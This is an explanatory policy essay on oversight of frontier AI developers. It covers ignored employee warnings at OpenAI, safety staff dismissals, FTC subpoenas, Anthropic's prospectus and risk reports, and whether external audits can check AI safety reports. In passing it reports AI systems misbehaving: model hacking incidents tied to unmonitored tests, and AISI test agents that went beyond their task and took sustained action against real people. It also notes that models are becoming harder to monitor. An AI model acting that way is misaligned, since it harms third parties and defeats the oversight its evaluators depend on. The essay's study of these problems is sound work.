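The RAISE Act adds no employee protections, so people in New York have to rely on the state's general whistleblower law. At the federal level, Senator Chuck Grassley introduced the bipartisan AI Whistleblower Protection Act in May 2025. It would protect employees and contractors who report security flaws, or dangers that the company has failed to address. Companies could not make people sign these rights away. The bill would not pay rewards for reporting.

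### Warnings that OpenAI did not act on

Protecting employees from punishment does not ensure that managers act on their warnings. *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn't doing enough about security* (2026), a New York Times investigation reprinted in Business Standard, reports that two OpenAI employees e-mailed top executives months before the attack on Hugging Face. They worried that the company was not properly monitoring its newest models during tests. Executives replied that the tests had to proceed as quickly as possible so that the models could come out on time. The employees said that OpenAI added no new security measures.

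In *消息称 AI 失控前 OpenAI 已接到员工警告，但高层选择无视*, a Chinese summary of the investigation, 杨 (2026) reports that an OpenAI spokesperson said the company took every safety report seriously, had special channels for raising concerns, and was slowing some of its research while it strengthened its testing. Independent security researchers told the Times that OpenAI had at first disregarded their warnings about other flaws as well.

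The Times had seen the messages, so this account doesn't depend only on the employees' memories. The two employees identified the right weakness, since OpenAI later acknowledged that its monitors were not running on the tests in question. This doesn't establish that they predicted the attack, and an executive at a large company may receive many warnings that turn out to be unfounded. But if OpenAI had published a risk report that spring without their objection, readers could not have known from it that the company's own staff disagreed.

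SB 53's reporting system might have helped by getting the warning past the executives to the board. The system was already in force, but the employees sent e-mails instead, and their concern about monitoring may not have met the law's definition of a catastrophic danger. A developer could address this itself by giving directors every written safety objection from its staff, along with management's answer, before they review a risk report.

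### Three dismissals at OpenAI

In early October 2026, OpenAI fired three employees who worked on safety: Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang. They alleged that the company had punished them for being outspoken or for working with outside researchers, as NPR's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) reports. OpenAI said it had fired them for repeatedly mishandling sensitive information, and that the mishandling went beyond their work with an outside evaluation group.

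Two of the three had helped investigate the attack on Hugging Face. Korbak was the technical contact for METR and Redwood Research during their inquiry. He said a manager told him he was dismissed for communicating with METR, but gave no details. Wang said the stated reason for her dismissal was her access to an executive's email account. She said she had once needed that access for work and had been unable to get it removed.

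The public evidence does not show who is right. OpenAI shared an internal memo in which a research leader wrote, "We do not terminate employees for raising concerns." Companies need to protect secrets, and an employee who has raised safety concerns can also break a security rule. But other employees cannot see the evidence either, and they may conclude that talking to evaluators is dangerous. NPR reports that the three warned of this chilling effect in a letter to OpenAI's safety leadership.

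The case also exposes a weakness in outside evaluations, because evaluators depend on employees to tell them which records might be missing. If employees risk their jobs by helping, the evaluation will be less accurate even if the company provides everything the evaluators think to request. A written agreement on what staff may discuss would protect both the employees and the company's secrets.

### Questions from Congress and the Federal Trade Commission

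Voluntary requests have produced less information from OpenAI. After the attack, Representatives Pat Ryan and Greg Casar wrote to the company asking whether it knew of similar incidents. Fortune (2026) reports that, according to Ryan, OpenAI refused to answer. Alex Bores, a New York legislator who campaigned for AI regulation, asked whether this proved the need for mandatory rules. A company faces no penalty for not answering a letter from two members of Congress, although a congressional committee can issue a subpoena.

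The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the U.S. consumer protection agency, has more power. In October 2026 it confirmed that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI over possible violations of consumer law, according to CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (2026). It reportedly asked for documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy. Later that month it demanded testimony from Anthropic's executives and said people at other AI companies had received similar demands, according to Axios' *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* (2026).

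The FTC can act against unfair or deceptive business practices, so it could challenge a developer that advertised a safeguard it did not have. It generally cannot fine a company for a first deceptive statement, but it can obtain an order and seek fines if the company violates that order. Its investigators may improve accuracy more than its penalties do, because they can compare public statements with internal records and question the people who wrote them.

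The inquiries could also discourage openness. Anthropic published a detailed account of the failure of its own filters, and has said that the FTC's investigation could bring significant costs. Nothing indicates that its disclosure caused the investigation. But if the developers that disclose the most face the most questions, they will be in the same position as the companies that admitted to weak controls. The FTC could avoid this by being more lenient with companies that make prompt, voluntary corrections and by also investigating companies that disclose little.

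### Anthropic's prospectus and its risk reports

In 2026, Anthropic described its risks both in risk reports, which follow its own safety policy and SB 53's ban on false statements, and in a prospectus, which falls under the Securities Act of 1933. If a prospectus contains a materially false statement or misleading omission, people who bought the shares can sue the company for their losses without proving that it intended to mislead them. Directors and the banks that arranged the sale can be liable too, unless they investigated with reasonable care.

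The potential liability is far higher than under SB 53. Buyers could in principle recover up to the price they paid, and the offering raised $81.3 billion. Actual damages would usually be much smaller, because buyers cannot recover losses that the false statement did not cause.

No regulator vouches for Anthropic's prospectus. The cover states that the SEC has not judged its accuracy and that claiming otherwise is a crime. The company's auditor checks the financial statements, but not whether Anthropic has correctly described the chance of its models causing a catastrophe.

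The risk reports give a reader much more to test than the prospectus does. The August report argues for its ratings step by step and describes specific incidents and missing safeguards. Mowshowitz, who has long warned about extinction from AI, complains that the prospectus mentions existential risk only briefly and treats misalignment mostly as an ordinary business problem. He considers much of it repetitive boilerplate and thinks it plays down the danger "quite a lot."

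The safety policy behind the risk reports treats automated AI research as a danger. In Mowshowitz's reading, the business plan in the prospectus centers on using AI to improve AI, and the prospectus warns that Anthropic will lose to its rivals if it fails to achieve this. Both descriptions can be true, but someone who read only the prospectus would think mainly about the risk that progress will be too slow.

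Liability may explain some of this contrast, since vague warnings are safer in court than specific estimates. The documents also have different purposes. A prospectus covers threats to the buyers' money, such as lawsuits and shortages of computing power, while a risk report covers threats to everyone else. A company could write both honestly and still give readers very different impressions of the danger.

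Anthropic's listing in November 2026 allows a better comparison. Shareholders can now sue over a false statement in a risk report if it misled them about the value of their shares, though they must show that the company knew the statement was false or acted recklessly. If Anthropic's later reports contain fewer incidents and more general warnings than the August report, liability will probably have made them less informative, but if they contain more figures that outsiders can check, it may have made them more informative.

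## Whether the evidence carries over to AI safety reports

Most of the evidence that governance structures improve reports comes from company accounts and pollution readings. Anyone who expects the same structures to improve AI developers' safety reports is relying on an argument with three premises and a conclusion:

1. Some governance structures made other kinds of reports more accurate.
2. They worked because there was a standard to check reports against, the checker could see the evidence, errors tended to surface, and someone paid for the checking.
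3. AI safety reports have these four features, or developers and governments could give them these features.
4. So the same structures would make AI safety reports more accurate.

### Premise 1: the structures worked elsewhere

The premise that independent auditors report more accurately is well supported for measurements. In Gujarat, auditors reported pollution far more accurately when the plants neither chose nor paid them. The premise is less certain for company accounts, where most studies are correlational.

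A safety report's main conclusion is an estimate of risk, and there is little evidence that any governance structure makes such estimates more accurate. German supervisors approved each of the banks' loan models, but the banks still understated the risk of the loans that affected their capital. So even if audits correct pollution readings, they may not correct a developer's estimate of the risk of catastrophe. But safety reports also contain many plain facts, such as whether a filter was running, and these are more like pollution readings than forecasts.

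### Premise 2: why they worked

Nobody has tested the four features one at a time. The Gujarat researchers changed several things at once, and the Sarbanes-Oxley Act changed even more. The main support for the premise is that structures have failed where a feature was missing. For example, WorldCom's auditor had accounting rules to apply, but managers denied it access to the computerized ledger.

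Enron's accounts were badly wrong even though its auditor had rules to apply, knew the disputed partnerships well and earned millions of dollars in fees. The premise therefore needs a fifth feature, that the checker must not depend on the company. This makes the argument harder to apply to AI, because outside evaluators depend on developers for access even when they refuse payment.

### Premise 3: is there a standard to check against?

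Auditors can check a company's revenue against detailed accounting rules, but no comparable rules exist for the risks of frontier AI. In *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026) explain that most standards for managing AI risk predate general-purpose models and were written for narrow-purpose systems. They also find no stable scientific consensus on what should replace those standards. Brundage and colleagues add that standards bodies take years to update their rules, while AI can change within months.

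The White House accord shows the problem, since its auditors may start work before they know what to check. According to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, each company also aims to have an independent board committee review its compliance by January 31, 2027, the day the minimum standards for internal controls are due. Some of those committees could meet before the standards are in place.

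Existing tests are also becoming less useful. By February 2026, Anthropic's models had reached the top of the scale on most of the company's tests of independent work, so the tests could no longer show whether a new model was more capable. Anthropic relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees instead, according to METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026). Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues warn in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026) that the abilities that matter for automating AI research are getting harder to measure. The UK government's AI Security Institute reports in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that frontier models are also becoming harder to oversee.

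Even without a universal standard, auditors could start by checking whether a developer did what it said it would do. Ziosi and colleagues separate questions on which scientists disagree from agreed practices that companies carry out badly. Auditors could check many of these practices now. For example, if a developer says that it filters out requests for help with biological weapons, an auditor could check whether the filter is on without a new theory of risk.

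The weakness of this approach is that developers write their own promises and can make them easier to keep. Anthropic reworded two of its danger thresholds in 2026, perhaps for good reasons. An auditor could apply both the old and new wording and publish the results, so readers could see whether the rewording changed the auditor's conclusion.

### Premise 3: can the checker see the evidence?

In October 2026, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that a team from METR had begun to receive access similar to an employee's. Earlier reviewers had less access. For *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes worked only from the internal version of the August report, and Anthropic could have vetoed publication of their review. They could assess the report's reasoning but could not compare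 the report with the company's records.

Access to private material has already revealed a difference between what Anthropic told the public and what it wrote internally. Its public August report said that AI had not yet doubled the speed of its research. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic was less certain in the unpublished version. Its central estimate there was a speedup of just under two times, which it thought was more likely too high than too low, but it also considered a speedup above two plausible. METR calculated from the private figures that one indicator implied a speedup of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two."

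The difference mattered because Anthropic's threshold for automated AI research was a doubled pace of progress. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models in use on July 15 was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold. The public wording matched Anthropic's best estimate but left out how close the call was.

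Readers, however, have to take much of METR's work on trust. Anthropic removed from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying the evidence could help other developers move faster. METR could still publish its main conclusions about risk and a table listing which important evidence it could and could not discuss.

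A second evaluator with the same access could check METR's work without publishing secrets. The two evaluators might still disagree, because much of the removed evidence had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both METR and Anthropic were unsure how to weigh it.

### Premise 3: do errors surface?

An error in a developer's estimate of a rare catastrophe might not be discovered for decades, if ever. Smaller errors are often discovered by luck. For example, Anthropic found its models' hacking incidents only after OpenAI's disclosure prompted a search. In a letter published by the Office of Rep. Casar, members of Congress asked Anthropic to commit to publishing a full timeline and METR's complete findings.

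An outside tip revealed another failure. The Next Web reports that in April 2026 Anthropic confirmed that a few contractors had exploited a flaw to use its models for unassigned work. The flaw remained open for several weeks. For about two of those weeks, it gave access to Mythos Preview, one of Anthropic's most capable models, without filters to block help with biological weapons. Anthropic contained the problem within 90 minutes of learning about it.

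Auditors can check for factual errors directly instead of relying on chance to expose them. They can list the ways to access a model, try them, and compare the results with the report. This could have exposed both the contractors' route and the missing filters, but it would not show whether a 0.1% estimate should have been 1%.

### Premise 3: can audits keep up with the models?

An audit of an AI safety report can be out of date when it appears, whereas an audit of company accounts stays relevant for some time because the accounts describe a year that has ended. METR began reviewing the automated research section of Anthropic's February report on March 6 and published its findings on May 8. By then Anthropic had a more capable model, Mythos Preview, which neither document covered. METR published its review of the equivalent section in the August report on November 5, nearly four months after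 the date of the models it assessed. Five days later, Anthropic told investors that it had met the threshold.

Brundage and colleagues accept that an audit's conclusions can become misleading within days or weeks. They propose that auditors state the assumptions behind each finding, and that the finding lapse when an assumption no longer holds. For example, a finding that filters run on every platform would lapse when the developer launched a new platform. Auditors could examine slow-changing matters such as board oversight at regular intervals, review major changes as they happen, and use software to monitor settings that can change overnight.

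This answer works better for safeguards than for a model's abilities. Software can check a filter every minute, but a new model may need new tests, and experts need time to interpret the results.

### Premise 3: who would do the work, and who would pay?

Too few people are qualified to evaluate frontier models, and a rush to hire more could lower the quality of audits. Brundage and colleagues suggest accrediting auditors at several levels and training university researchers, many of whom already have the technical skills. They also worry that a developer might sue a far smaller evaluation group after a critical finding hurt the developer's share price, and that groups might therefore refuse to audit the most dangerous systems. They favor limited legal protection for auditors who act in good faith and follow good practice, written so that someone remains liable if people are harmed.

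Dividing the work would make the shortage less severe. Anthropic is also working with the consulting firm Accenture and with SecureBio, which specializes in biological threats. A large firm could check access records and safeguard settings, freeing the few experts on frontier models to examine the tests and the reasoning.

Paying for outside checks is a different problem, because the people who would suffer most from an AI catastrophe are neither the developer's customers nor its shareholders. Investors want audited accounts because their own money is at stake, but the public cannot refuse to do business with a developer whose report it distrusts. Other industries often accepted outside checks only after people had died. For example, the United States began requiring approval of new drugs after the medicine sulfanilamide killed more than 100 people in 1937.

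The Gujarat case shows that audits can be accurate even when the harm falls on outsiders. The auditors' readings became more accurate once the factories stopped choosing and paying them, even though the people living nearby did not hire them either. But the factories had not volunteered for this change, and AI developers would have little reason to give up the same control unless a government, an insurer or a major customer required it.

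### Facts, judgments and probabilities

The case for applying this evidence to AI safety reports is much stronger for some statements in a report than for others. Some statements are facts, such as which tests the developer ran on which model, and the results. Others are judgments about method, such as whether a test was hard enough to reveal a dangerous ability. The report's conclusion is usually an overall probability, even if the developer states it only as "low" or "very low."

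One short argument in Anthropic's February 2026 report contains all three. Anthropic was considering whether its model Claude Opus 4.6 might soon automate research. It asked 16 employees whether the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the tools around it. The table paraphrases the argument and gives METR's findings.

| Anthropic's claim | Kind of claim | METR's finding | Could an auditor check it today? |
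|---|---|---|---|
| No participant believed that the model met the threshold | Fact | One participant never directly answered the question | Yes, by reading the answers |
| The model is not close to fully automating research, with AI research serving as an early sign for other fields | Judgment of method | Probably right, but the survey was weak evidence and Anthropic did not argue for using AI research as the early sign | Partly, by having experts examine the survey and the reasoning |
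| The risk is therefore low for now | Overall probability | The risk was very low, but the evidence in the report was inadequate to establish it | Only whether it follows from the evidence and matches what the authors believe |

METR easily found the factual error once it had the details. Five of the 16 employees first gave answers other than "unlikely." Anthropic contacted them and concluded that they had been thinking of a different threshold or had become more doubtful about the model on reflection. Four then gave answers consistent with Anthropic's claim, but the fifth never directly answered the question. METR saw only summaries of these conversations and found no sign of strong pressure on the employees. An auditor with the original messages could also check for such pressure.

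METR's criticisms of the method required more expertise. The lowest available answer was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)," so an employee who put the chance at 40% would have ticked the same box as one who put it at 1%. Fifteen such answers are therefore weak evidence that the chance is very low. METR recommended adding an option for less than 1% or letting people write any percentage. It also thought the survey's wording might have nudged employees toward reassuring answers, because one heading referred to abilities "that we don't expect to see."

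Reviewers could agree fairly quickly that the survey needed better options, but they might argue much longer over another of METR's points, that AI could greatly speed up research without automating all of it. For example, humans might still choose the direction while AI ran every experiment. Anthropic's argument addressed only full automation, and no audit standard specifies how much partial automation is dangerous.

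An auditor can check whether a "very low" rating of overall risk is honest by asking each of the report's authors privately for a number and publishing the range, though no auditor can confirm the rating itself by waiting to see what happens. At NASA before the Challenger accident, this would have revealed the thousandfold gap between the engineers' and the managers' estimates. Anthropic's August report included a review by a Claude model, which disclosed that the decision to raise the misalignment rating "was genuinely contested inside the company," according to The Next Web. A range of numbers might be informative there too, because it would show how far apart the two sides were.

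The argument therefore works well for facts, moderately well for judgments of method, and poorly for the accuracy of overall probabilities. Even for facts it may not hold, because a developer whose auditors check only facts has a reason to publish fewer of them. A rule could prevent this by listing the facts every report must contain, including the exact version of each model tested, the platforms where each safeguard ran, and any tests the developer ran but left out.

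### The danger of false confidence

Some sceptics think a weak check is worse than none, because it makes people trust a report they should doubt. Gyges argues that METR lacks the independence, staff and authority to be a meaningful check on Anthropic, and that presenting METR as such a check is so suspicious that it looks like an attempt to evade oversight.

Financial auditing gives some support to this worry, since many people believe an audit guarantees that there was no fraud, while auditors promise much less. Readers could similarly assume that auditors who confirmed a safety report's facts had also confirmed its estimate of catastrophic risk. Even METR's careful reviews could mislead, since a reader may remember that METR agreed the risk was "very low" and forget that it found the evidence inadequate.

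Several findings would count against the sceptics:

- Audited sections of safety reports turn out to contain fewer errors than unaudited ones when someone searches both equally hard.
- Developers delay models or raise their risk ratings because of what auditors find.
- Readers who learn exactly what the auditors examined do not become more trusting of the rest of the report. Researchers could test this now by giving randomly chosen readers different versions of the same report.

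So far, METR's reviews have corrected facts and improved arguments, but they have not changed a rating in any known case. However, METR did publish its view that Anthropic might already have crossed its threshold, which it would not have done if its reviews were only for show.

### The case for government testing

Other sceptics want governments to test the models themselves instead of relying on developers' reports. A developer cannot dismiss a regulator with legal powers the way it can stop inviting an evaluator it dislikes. Gyges contrasts METR with the government supervisors who work inside banks. *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) points out that aviation regulators can likewise inspect new aircraft technology.

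Governments have begun to build the necessary expertise. The UK founded AISI in 2023, and according to its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, AISI studied more than 30 frontier systems over the next two years. AISI's results can contradict a developer's, much as the repeat readings in Gujarat contradicted the auditors'.

But government testers make mistakes too. In August 2026 AISI disclosed that AI agents in one of its hacking tests had gone beyond their task and taken sustained action against real people. It paused its riskiest hacking tests, tightened the agents' internet access and added live monitoring (*Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities*, 2026). By October it could resume most of its testing. The public learned of the incident from AISI's own account, so a government tester's reports about itself may need outside checks as well.

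According to Kolt and colleagues, a government body would need secure handling of secrets, technical skill, the legal authority and resources to act, and independence to use safety information well. They say governments would need to develop this new combination of abilities. Under their plan, developers would still report to the government, which could then ask for more information or run further tests. Brundage and colleagues prefer private auditors under public supervision, partly because this avoids giving any one institution too much power over AI.

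If audited company reports and government tests of the same models consistently agreed, that would weaken the view that only government testing is adequate. The view would gain support if government testers repeatedly found dangers that both the developers and their auditors had missed.

Failures that no test of a model could reveal would also count against it, and one has already occurred. Anthropic left filters off for eleven months, but only on the platforms its contractors used, so a government team testing Claude through the public service would probably have found them working.
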